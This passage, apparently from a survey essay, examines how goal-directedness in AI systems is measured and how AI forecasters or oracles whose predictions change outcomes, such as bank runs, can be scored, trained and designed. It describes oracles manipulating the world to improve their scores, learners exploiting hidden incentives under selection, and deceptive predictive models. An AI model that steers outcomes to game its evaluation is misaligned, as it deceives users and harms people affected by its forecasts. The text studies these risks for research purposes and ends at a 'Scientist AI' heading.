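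A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, since a hugely negative $\beta$ gives perfect predictions of its moves. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

Doubling all the utilities makes no difference, because the researcher can halve $\beta$ to compensate. Older methods of inferring goals from behaviour do not adjust $\beta$ in this way. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the average log probability for the perfect mouse would be −0.13, and doubling the utilities would change it to −0.018, so the mouse would seem to want the cheese more just because the researcher had chosen a different scale.

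As noted earlier, a system scores zero towards anything it can't affect. If no move changes the chance of cheese, every policy attains the same average utility. The most random policy with that utility chooses every move with equal probability, so the goal predicts the system's moves no better than chance.

If the researcher suspects a goal but doesn't know which one, MEG can be defined as the highest score over a class of utility functions. In the mouse and cheese example, only three possibilities matter: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care. If a system takes instructions, the target has to include the instruction. Otherwise, a robot that fetches or removes cheese on request would seem not to care about cheese.

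MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions are linked to a final result only through some earlier event, the system scores at least as high towards the earlier event as towards the result. A system that is goal-directed about next week must therefore also be goal-directed about tomorrow. This makes goals easier to find, because a researcher needn't follow events very far, but it also means that a high score doesn't show that the system values the target for its own sake. For example, the mouse on the ice scores at least as high under MEG towards its position as towards the cheese, even though under the causal definition it valued the cheese and not its position.

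### The CliffWorld experiments

For problems with many decisions, a computer finds the best $\beta$ by calculating the most random policy for the current $\beta$, comparing that policy's average utility with the system's, and adjusting $\beta$ until the two match. This requires running different policies in the environment, so a log of the system's behaviour alone is enough only if the researcher already knows what each action leads to.

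MacDermott and colleagues measured MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The player starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. On each move, there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the player one square further up than intended. The player gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for stepping on a cliff square and loses 1 for any other square. They measured MEG towards this reward, and also towards the reward that best explained the moves, out of those a small neural network could find.

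In the first experiment, the player took the best move except for a certain share of random moves.

| Share of random moves | MEG towards the game's reward | MEG towards the best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the moves become more random, as expected. But the gap between the columns is surprisingly large, given that the player with 10% random moves plays the real game quite well. The likely reason is that this player makes every kind of mistake equally often, while the policies that MEG uses for prediction rarely make serious ones, such as stepping off the cliff. A neural network that learns its own reward can find one that penalises such mistakes only lightly. If this explanation is right, MEG can give far too low a score to a system that pursues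 a goal clumsily, even when the researcher has guessed the goal correctly.

The second experiment used perfect players and made the goal easier by extending it over more squares.

| Goal squares | MEG towards the game's reward | MEG towards the best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the middle column falls because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The slight rise from three squares to four doesn't fit this explanation, and they don't discuss it. The last column stays high because the player always heads for the nearest goal squares. A reward for those squares alone predicts its path better than the real reward does, so an observer who trusted the highest score would infer a narrower goal than the player was built for.

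With one goal square, the best-fitting reward the network finds scores lower than the real one. An ideal search over all rewards would score at least as high as the real reward, but the network can get stuck on a poor solution. In practice, MEG for an unknown goal is therefore only a lower bound, and a low score may mean that the search failed.

### A forecaster that names an outcome

The paper contains no forecasters, but its formula applies to them directly. The sealed bank forecaster answers "fail" or "survive", and the target is whether its answer is correct. Suppose the forecaster can see files that determine whether the bank will fail, much as the mouse can see the cheese, and reads them correctly 80% of the time. It then scores 0.19 nats towards being correct, the same as the mouse. Its score towards the bank failing is zero, because a sealed forecast has no influence on the bank.

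Two forecasters can be right equally often but have different scores. Suppose a second forecaster learns only whether each bank is weak or sound. For both kinds of bank, the more likely outcome happens 80% of the time, and the forecaster always predicts it. This forecaster is also right 80% of the time, but it scores 0.69 because it always makes the best choice given what it knows.

Language models raise a further problem because they usually pick each word at random, according to the probabilities they calculate. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At temperature 1, the program samples words with the calculated probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likelier words more strongly, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the likeliest. Suppose a model correctly calculates a 70% chance that a bank will fail and then has to answer in one word.

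| Temperature | Chance of answering "fail" | Share of answers that are correct | MEG towards being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 54% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 0.26 |
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 0.69 |

Every row uses the same network, with the same estimate of 70%. Only the program that picks the word changes, yet the score rises from nearly zero to the maximum. The Bayesian test also rated the sampler lower, though it classified both as agents. MEG measures the network and the sampling program together, so a researcher who reports a score for "the model" has to report the temperature too.

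This doesn't mean MEG is wrong, because at temperature 1 the answers really are poor choices for somebody who wants to be correct. Always answering "fail" would be right more often. But the change has nothing to do with whether the forecaster is an epistemic or instrumental system. If only the bank's condition shaped the 70% estimate, lowering the temperature doesn't give the network an incentive to start bank runs.

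### A forecaster that states a probability

The scores change again if the forecaster states a probability instead of naming an outcome. Suppose it can answer in steps of 10% from 0% to 100%, and the utility is the squared-error score. If the true chance is 70%, the only best answer is 70%. A forecaster that always gives the best answer reaches the maximum score, which is $\ln 11 = 2.40$ nats for eleven options. The network that reached 12% of the maximum when it sampled a word at temperature 1 reaches 100% when it reports the probability it used to sample that word.

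The maximum also depends on how precise the forecaster's answers can be. With whole percentages there are 101 options, so the same perfect forecaster scores $\ln 101 = 4.62$, even though it has no more information about the bank than before. MacDermott and colleagues warn that replacing a coarse variable with a fine-grained one can affect MEG. A forecaster is a particularly clear case because the number of decimal places isn't determined by anything about banks.

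Systematic errors can lower a forecaster's MEG score or leave it at the maximum. A forecaster that always says 80% when the true probability is 70% scores about 0.98 on the eleven-option scale, because MEG can predict its answers only by treating them as noisy attempts at 70%. One that always says 0% scores the full 2.40, because 0% is the worst possible answer and MEG scores a forecaster that always picks the worst answer as highly as one that always picks the best. The optional minus sign is therefore worth using for forecasters.

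A base language model's action can be described as stating a probability, which is closer to what training rewards, or as sampling, which is closer to what users see. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the same network can score near the bottom of the measure's scale under one and at the very top under the other.

### Why a model's own text is the wrong target

MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness from the text it writes would not be very insightful, because every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is broad enough. For any model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt, one can write down a utility function that rewards exactly those replies, and only that model pursues this "goal" perfectly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, the model scores $\ln 50{,}000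 \approx 10.8$ nats for every piece it writes, and so would a program that answered every prompt with fixed gibberish.

Sampling from the model doesn't make the score more informative. If the utility of each text is $\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it, the formula with $\beta = 1$ reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. The score is then the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy of the model's text, so it measures only how far the text is from random word pieces.

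The paper's remedy is to leave the system's own actions out of the target. In CliffWorld, the rewards depended on the player's position, not its moves. For a language model, the target could be whether a program it wrote passes its tests, or whether a user sends money after reading its message. The other remedy is to penalise complicated utility functions, which is similar to the universal prior in the Bayesian test. With an outside target, the researcher may fail to measure something the system is strongly directed towards. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goals, and say that a system may have goals even when those variables provide no evidence of them.

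A MEG score also applies only to the situations in which it was measured. Two policies that differ in a single early move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. A goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar situations may fail elsewhere because it only tended to coincide with the real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG under interventions, as in the causal definition, but leave this for later work.

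### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, criticises MEG using variations on the mouse example. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because any system would count as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

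Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate the reply that MEG gives this mouse a score of zero. They argue that this doesn't show the mouse lacks the goal, because zero is the highest score any mouse could get in the empty maze. They are right, but this is a different objection from the first one, that MEG is too permissive. Here the problem is that MEG can't distinguish a mouse that searches every corner for cheese from one that sleeps, since both score zero. A defender can accept this, because MEG is only meant to measure evidence for a goal, and can suggest testing the mouse in a maze that contains cheese.

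The sealed forecaster also scores zero for goal-directedness towards the bank's failure only because it is sealed. While sealed, a forecaster that would start a bank run once the newspaper printed its answers gets the same score as an honest one.

The stone that replaces the mouse is an easier case. It can't move, so random behaviour and the best possible behaviour are again the same. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the result about influence may already handle this case. The upper bound also handles it, because a stone with one option can score at most $\ln 1 = 0$.

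In the last variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the MEG score depends on how one formalises the case, because the mouse's choices could lead to different states with the same utility. But MEG is provably zero whenever every policy has the same average utility, however many different states there are on the way. The score becomes positive only if the researcher chooses a target that distinguishes falling in from the left from falling in from the right. The choice of target matters, as MacDermott and colleagues say themselves, but the black hole doesn't add a new difficulty.

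Two of their other objections are harder to answer. One is that it is difficult to tell a goal from a more specific version of it, a problem the Bayesian test also faced. The problem arose in CliffWorld, where a reward for the nearest squares scored higher than the reward the researchers had used to compute the player's moves. The description that predicts best gets the highest score, even if it isn't the goal the player was built to pursue.

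The other problem arises with several agents. If two mice watch each other and choose at the same moment, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the graph contains a loop that MEG's formalism does not allow. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A researcher can avoid the loop by holding the second mouse's decision rule fixed and treating it as part of the environment. That would be reasonable for depositors with stable habits, but it would fail if they and the forecaster were each learning to predict the other.

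### Attributing beliefs and goals together

To calculate MEG, the researcher has to know what each action really leads to. A system with a clear goal but false beliefs can therefore look aimless, like a mouse that searches carefully in the wrong place. Some formalisms avoid this by attributing beliefs and a goal at the same time.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether such a description is consistent with the system's inner workings, instead of measuring how well it predicts. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which the decision-maker can't see the state of the world directly. It gets clues, chooses actions and earns rewards that depend on the hidden state. Biehl and Virgo take a machine whose internal states are known and look for an *interpretation map* $\psi$, which assigns to each internal state $m$ a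 belief about the hidden state. The map has to meet two conditions:

1. When an input moves the machine from $m$ to $m'$, the belief $\psi(m')$ must be what Bayes' rule gives for $\psi(m)$ and that input.
2. In every state, the machine's output must be the best action for its belief.

Their worked example is a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1. It outputs 2 if the number is at least 0.1188, and 1 otherwise. If we interpret the number as the probability that a hidden object is in the first of two states, each input changes it exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and 0.1188 is the right point at which to switch actions in a known decision problem. Without this interpretation, the threshold would probably seem arbitrary.

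A machine that meets only the first condition is a Bayesian reasoner. Biehl and Virgo say that such a reasoner is not an agent, because it has neither a goal nor actions that could serve one. Formal criteria rarely give such a direct answer. A reasoner of this kind is close to the idea of an epistemic system.

Unfortunately, the answer changes once the reasoner reports its belief. Suppose the bank forecaster's internal state represents an 80% chance of failure, and the forecaster prints "80%". An observer may treat the printing as an action and the squared-error score as the reward. Printing 80% is then the best action given the belief, so the forecaster meets the second condition and counts as an agent, although nothing inside it has changed. The observer can do this because the reward in a POMDP interpretation need not exist physically, and the machine never sees it. The causal definition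 had the same problem, since whether the sealed forecaster counted as an agent depended on whether the modeller included the score in the diagram.

Any deterministic machine also meets the conditions trivially under some interpretation. The interpretation needs only a hidden state that always matches the machine's internal state, and a reward for whatever output the machine gives in that state. The machine then has perfectly accurate beliefs about this imaginary world and always acts optimally in it. More natural interpretations are harder to find, because Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating, and a trained network will usually update only approximately. Their conditions also don't depend on how the machine was created, so a frozen network can qualify, unlike under the causal definition.

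### One state for belief and desire

McGregor and colleagues use only the system's outward behaviour. They imagine an environment that sends the system inputs and produces a success signal the system never sees. The supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. They call this combination a *teleo-environment*. It represents both the system's supposed beliefs about its surroundings and its supposed goal, which can't easily be separated. They call the result a normative-epistemic state, where "normative" refers to the goal and "epistemic" to the beliefs.

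Every system has at least one such description. In an environment where success never occurs, all behaviour is equally good, so any system is optimal, including a coin. A stricter criterion requires the system to be the only optimal one. The "no-go theorem" shows that every deterministic system can meet this requirement, and the companion paper by McGregor and colleagues also proves that no other system can. In the paper's version of the world that punishes any deviation, each step before the punishment offers a 75% chance of success. The specified system is then certain to succeed eventually, while one that deviates at the third step does slightly worse because it fails with probability $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$.

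A random system can't be uniquely optimal because it is a mixture of other systems. Its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well or better. The result for a language model therefore also depends on temperature, since the model is uniquely optimal for some combination of beliefs and goal at temperature 0 but for none at temperature 1.

The second half of that verdict is weaker if the comparison covers only systems without memory. The companion paper adapts a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to turn off at the second exit but can't remember whether they have passed the first. If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the chance of success is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the driver should choose at random. The same reasoning applies to a forecaster that forgets each answer and says "fail" 70% of the time. Among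 forecasters without memory, it would be uniquely optimal if success required a particular sequence of ten answers, seven of them "fail", because $p^7(1-p)^3$ is highest at $p = 0.7$. This goal is contrived, but it shows that random sampling doesn't rule out a goal in systems with limited memory.

Mixing belief and desire also affects how the attributed beliefs change. Suppose the first step succeeds with probability 0.9, which leads to environment X, and otherwise leads to environment Y. The system can't tell which one it is in. A further success would require action A in X and action B in Y. The best choice is B, even though X is nine times as likely, because in X the goal has already been achieved and a further success adds nothing. McGregor and colleagues use the term *value-laden filtering* for this behaviour, in which the system acts as if it had updated its beliefs on not having succeeded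 yet, whether or not it has.

An epistemic system required to report its location would give a 90% probability of being in X. Someone inferring its beliefs from the action alone might conclude that it was certain it was in Y. But McGregor and colleagues also prove that one can always rewrite the environment so that success happens at most once, in which case the attributed beliefs follow the ordinary form of Bayes' rule. Both descriptions fit the system's behaviour equally well, so we can't tell from behaviour whether its beliefs are independent of its goal.

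Every system has a description with a goal, so finding one is no evidence against a system being purely epistemic. The framework also has no useful description of such a system without a goal. The nearest thing is the environment where success never occurs, but any output is optimal there, so the forecaster's answer of 80% would reveal nothing about whether it expects the bank to fail. An outside observer can therefore infer a forecaster's beliefs from its answers only by attributing some goal to it, even if that goal is just to be accurate.

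McGregor and colleagues also deliberately leave out the system's real environment. A sealed forecaster and a published one therefore have the same set of descriptions if they give the same answers to the same inputs, even though only the published one can cause a bank run.

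## Oracles whose predictions change the outcome

Once the newspaper prints the bank forecaster's answers, a forecast can help cause the failure it predicts. Machine learning researchers call this *performative prediction*, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalized mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a lender rates an applicant as likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes the default more likely.

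### Self-consistent and score-maximising forecasts

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear once people act on that model, and $\ell$ for the loss. Perdomo and colleagues define the *performative risk* as the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A *performatively optimal* model makes this as small as possible. A *performatively stable* model meets a different condition:

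$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

If the data are held fixed and only the parameters vary, a stable model is the best fit to the data it produced. Retraining on those data would therefore return the same model.

Suppose the forecast is a single probability $p$, and let $f(p)$ be the actual chance of the event once somebody has announced $p$. A stable forecast satisfies $p = f(p)$. It is *self-consistent*, meaning it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. The optimal forecast is *score-maximising*, meaning it earns the best average score after counting its own effect on the outcome.

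The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's task as finding algorithms whose models do well on the data they themselves induce. That makes sense for a company that wants low losses, but it can be the wrong aim for an oracle, because one way to do well is to make the world easier to predict.

### Changing the strength of the influence

Suppose that announcing a failure probability of $p$ makes the bank's actual chance of failure $0.2 + 0.6p$. The only self-consistent forecast is 50%, since $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. If $q$ is the actual chance, the average squared error is, as for the sealed forecaster,

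$$q(1-q) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the second measures how wrong the forecast is. A forecaster with no influence on the outcome can reduce only the second term, but this one can also reduce the first. If it announces 0%, the chance of failure falls to 20%, so its loss is $0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20$, which is lower than the loss of 0.25 for the accurate forecast of 50%.

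Now suppose depositors start paying less attention to the newspaper, and the chance of failure becomes $0.4 + 0.2p$.

| Forecast | Chance of failure, strong influence | Loss | Chance of failure, weak influence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.24 | 45% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.24 | 55% | 0.29 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 | 60% | 0.40 |

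The self-consistent forecast is still 50%, but it now also has the lowest loss. A system that only fits its forecast to the facts therefore outputs 50% before and after the change, while one that selects forecasts for their effect on its score outputs 0% or 100% before the change and 50% after it.

This intervention is the kind the causal definition uses, and it distinguishes an epistemic forecaster from one that exploits its influence. The sealed forecaster in the earlier example responded to every change in the failure rate, as any good predictor would. Here the change leaves the self-consistent forecast fixed, so the accurate answer stays the same and only the incentive changes. An epistemic system that knows about its influence can solve $p = f(p)$ and still answer 50% both times.

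When the self-consistent forecast is 50% and the influence has slope $\alpha$, the loss is $0.25 + (1 - 2\alpha)(p - 0.5)^2$. The score-maximising forecast therefore jumps from 50% to 0% or 100% when the slope passes one half. The two forecasts agree under weak influence only because the setup is symmetric. If the chance of failure is $0.5 + 0.2p$, the self-consistent forecast is 62.5%, but the score-maximising forecast is 66.7%, which makes the actual chance 63.3%. This is an instance of a coin-flip example that Perdomo and colleagues use to show that the two kinds of forecast differ. Strengthening the influence to $0.25 + 0.6p$ leaves the self-consistent forecast at 62.5% and moves the score-maximising forecast to 100%, so the intervention works here too.

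The test only detects influence meant to improve the score. A forecaster that wanted the bank to fail would announce a 100% chance of failure under both arrangements, so the test would miss it, though its forecasts would be visibly inaccurate. Whether anyone could run such a test on a real system is a separate question.

### Which training leads to which forecast

Developers commonly respond to changing data by retraining. They publish a forecast, record what happens, fit a new forecast to the record and publish that. Under the strong influence, a forecast that starts at 90% moves to 74%, then 64%, then 59%, and so on towards 50%. Under the weak influence it approaches 50% faster, moving to 58% and then 52%. A researcher who checked before the forecasts settled could mistake this drift for a response to the incentive.

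Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough, and if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. If any of these conditions fails, refitting may never converge.

Refitting does not ensure that its end point scores well. With the strong influence, 50% has the highest average loss of any forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar example, in which methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the worst performative risk for a range of influence strengths. The paper's remedy is to optimise the performative risk directly, which someone who wants an honest oracle would hope to avoid.

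A gradient makes the difference between the two kinds of training precise. If $L(p)$ is the average loss, its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = 2\,(p - f(p)) + f'(p)\,(1 - 2p).$$

The first term comes from the error in the forecast, and the second from the forecast's effect on the outcome. At a forecast of 60% under strong influence, the terms are $0.08$ and $-0.12$, so the slope is $-0.04$. Training moves the forecast against the slope, which raises it towards 100%. With the first term alone, training would lower the forecast towards 50%.

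Programmers can remove the second term with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating weight updates. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, analysed this case as part of a longer study with Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) found that several other arrangements also lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so, including prediction markets in which each trader has little weight. All of these arrangements hold the outcome's probability fixed while the forecast is chosen.

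Ordinary training on a fixed set of past data has no second term, because nobody can differentiate through the behaviour of depositors. But a forecast's influence on the outcome can still shape the forecaster in other ways, such as through the selection among released versions described earlier. Suppose a developer tries one version of the forecaster in a town where it says 50%, and another in a similar town where it says 90%. Under strong influence, the second version's forecast makes the chance of failure 74%, so it is off by 16 points, while the first is exactly right. The second still has the lower average loss, 0.218 against 0.25, so a developer who keeps the version with the better record will keep the one whose forecast was further from the true chance. Reinforcement learning on realised scores has the same effect, since it tries different forecasts and repeats the ones that scored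 well.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) adds another way a model could come to influence outcomes, which requires no feedback from deployment. A model trained only on historical data might learn to seek good scores in general, then use its predictions to influence outcomes once its inputs indicate that it can. Such a model could not be distinguished from an honest one by its training loss.

#### When several forecasts would come true

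Oesterheld and colleagues have their own example of a newspaper's AI and a bank run. The chance of a run after a forecast of $p$ is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9),$$

which makes 10%, 60% and 90% all self-consistent. Refitting ends at 10% if it starts anywhere below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. The result depends on the first forecast the newspaper happened to print, and not on any preference of the forecaster's.

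With these numbers, a forecaster trained to maximise its realised score would announce that a run is certain. Announcing 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and gives an average squared error of 0.054, the lowest available, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of either 10% or 90%.

Checking accuracy afterwards would not easily reveal the oracle's influence on the outcome, and could not distinguish a prediction of 10% from one of 90%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies the general problem that predictors can shape the data even when no feasible computation can tell their predictions from the true outcomes. It also examines whether such predictors are worth having.

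### The hidden-incentive experiments

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether selection can make a learner respond to an incentive that has no effect under ordinary training. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner still fails to learn that behaviour, even with unlimited capacity and training.

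The first test was a prediction problem with two random numbers in each round, both centred on zero. Predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected error in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error in the next round, so it lowers the total expected error whenever that variance is larger than 0.25.

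The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but a learner that always defects gets −0.5 a round and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learners to maximise only the current reward, so defecting was the intended behaviour and cooperation meant that a learner was acting on the hidden incentive to raise future rewards.

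With ordinary training, the learners almost never acted on the hidden incentive in either test. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often failed both tests, especially when the intervals were short, even though the loss, the rewards and the inner training method had not changed.

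Failures occurred even when selection took place after every round, so they don't depend on selection looking at results over several rounds. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its score already includes the benefit when selection compares scores. To check this, they ran Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning method, without a population. In 10 of 30 runs it settled into mostly cooperating, apparently because its successive moves were correlated. These runs had a specially chosen starting point, though, and without one the method always learned to defect.

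The proposed fix was *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that the benefits of each learner's actions go to the next learner. It brought results on both tests back to nearly normal and stopped all the Q-learning failures. With ten learners and selection after every round, the learners still cooperated on up to 20% of moves.

The researchers also built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article made that type of user more interested in similar ones, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. A small network learned to predict clicks. In 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner and changed users' interests more. The audience usually collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Selection increased these changes only among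 learners with an accuracy above 60% and reduced them among weaker learners, perhaps because weak predictors have more room to improve by predicting better. Context swapping did not help here.

The experiments are good evidence that a loss function doesn't determine whether a predictor will exploit its influence, since the same loss gave both results. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers designed the environments to reward influence and the largest network had one hidden layer of 100 units. We can also infer little from them about whether a current language model, which has far more information about how people react, would find such strategies under a comparable selection step. None of these learners needed to represent the strategy it followed, because copying the most successful learners was enough.

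### Counterfactual oracles

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pessimistically assumes that an oracle would manipulate its users if that served its goal. The paper's *counterfactual oracle* chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes how the design occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it. The developer scores the oracle only when this happens. An answer that nobody reads can't start a bank run, so the oracle's best policy is to predict what happens when its answer stays secret. Everitt and colleagues drew this as a causal diagram with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no control incentive on the bank in the other copy.

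The oracle's answer may be wrong in the world where people read it. Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of failing if no forecast appears. The oracle predicts 30%, but if the forecast strongly influences the outcome, the actual chance rises to 38%. For a warning, an error caused by people's reactions can be what the user wants. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that anyone who asks about future risks hopes the predictions will be self-defeating. For a price forecast that traders rely on, the error would be a defect.

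*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that influence is not a fault in an oracle, because people consult one in order to be influenced by its answer. It proposes that the oracle answer with a set of probabilities that remains self-consistent after people react to it. The paper proves that such a set always exists, is never empty and shrinks to the usual single estimate when the forecast has no influence. In the bank-run example, if depositors treat a range as though some forecast inside it were right, "between 10% and 90%" would be self-consistent. That answer is honest and doesn't push the bank toward either outcome, but it would be of little use to a regulator.

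Erasure also has two practical problems. If the mechanism erases one answer in a hundred, the developer can learn only from that one, and users never see it. Erasing one forecast also does not undo the effect of forecasts that depositors read last week. The 2021 paper avoids the first problem by erasing answers only in the model that the system uses for planning. That model must then correctly predict what would happen if nobody read the oracle's answers.

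Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits how much information an answer can contain. This should make it hard for an answer to persuade a user to do anything elaborate. But it does little to protect the bank, since an oracle that can only answer "fail" or "survive" may still be able to start a run.

### Scoring rules for honest forecasts

Another approach lets people read the oracle's answers but changes how they are scored. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both proper. Proofs that a rule is proper usually assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956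 paper by McCarthy.

When forecasts can affect the outcome, strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, as Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that for every strictly proper rule, there is some pattern of influence under which the unique self-consistent forecast does not get the best score. They also showed that when the pattern of influence is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, a best-scoring forecast other than 0 or 1 is almost never self-consistent.

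Even a weak influence can cause sizeable errors. If forecasts are scored by squared error, the slope is 0.2, and the self-consistent forecast is 12.5%, then the best-scoring forecast is 0%, even though the event would still have a 10% chance. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random patterns of influence, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

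For events with two outcomes, given any limit on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes. The rule penalizes errors exponentially more as the forecast probability rises. By their formula, with a slope of 0.6 and a permitted error of 0.01, accuracy near a forecast of two thirds matters about 1,200 times as much as accuracy near one half. A network trained on such a rule would probably learn to predict well only where the penalties are large. They also proved that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect of uneven penalties.

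No such rule exists for three or more outcomes. Some error must remain, and it grows at least in proportion to the prediction's influence on the outcome. This is a serious limit because most interesting questions have more than two possible answers.

The rules also make the forecaster prefer either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, depending on the rule. In the bank-run example, a forecaster under the exponential rule would be accurate but would prefer the 90% forecast to the 10% one, unless the designer had reversed the rule. It would meet Oesterheld and colleagues' standard of honesty while choosing its answer to improve its score.

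*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes zero-sum competition between predictors instead. If two forecasters predict the same event and each receives its own squared-error score minus its rival's, the term $q(1-q)$ is the same for both and cancels, so neither can gain a lead by making the outcome more certain. Either could still gain one by pushing the outcome away from its rival's forecast, so some incentive to influence the world remains. But two forecasters at 50% in the earlier example would have no reason to change their forecasts.

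### Conditioning the prediction

A user can also change the question to ask for a forecast conditional on people's reaction to it. *Joint Scoring Rules* observes that a forecast affects the outcome only through that reaction, so the conditional forecast is no longer performative. For example, the newspaper could ask how likely the bank is to fail if depositors withdraw a tenth of their money. With the amount withdrawn fixed, the announcement has no further effect on whether the bank fails.

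The difficulty returns when someone uses several conditional forecasts to choose an action. Nobody can check a forecast about an option that wasn't taken, so a predictor can steer the user away from options whose results are hard to predict, as the critic did in the reinforcement learning example. *Joint Scoring Rules* cites a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm showing that, when scores treat the outcomes symmetrically, a decision maker can't be sure of both identifying and taking the best option.

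*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a more ambitious use of conditioning, which aims to get useful work out of a system that only predicts. The user describes a situation, such as a research group publishing an excellent plan for some problem, and asks a powerful predictive model what the plan would contain. One risk is that the model may actually be a deceptive agent. Another is that even an honest predictor could make unsafe predictions. This second risk grows as the user asks for more, because asking for more means conditioning on a less likely situation.

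Some invented numbers show how. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance that a hostile AI is already writing texts of this sort. Human researchers would produce a plan as good as the one described with probability 0.1%, and the AI would do so with probability 50%. Given that the plan exists, the chance that the AI wrote it is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.83.$$

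An honest predictor should then mostly predict what a hostile AI would write. The predictor has no goal of its own, but the text it shows the user may serve the hostile AI's goal. If the request were modest enough that people could fulfil it as easily as the AI, the chance that the predicted author is a hostile AI would stay at 1%.

### Scientist AI

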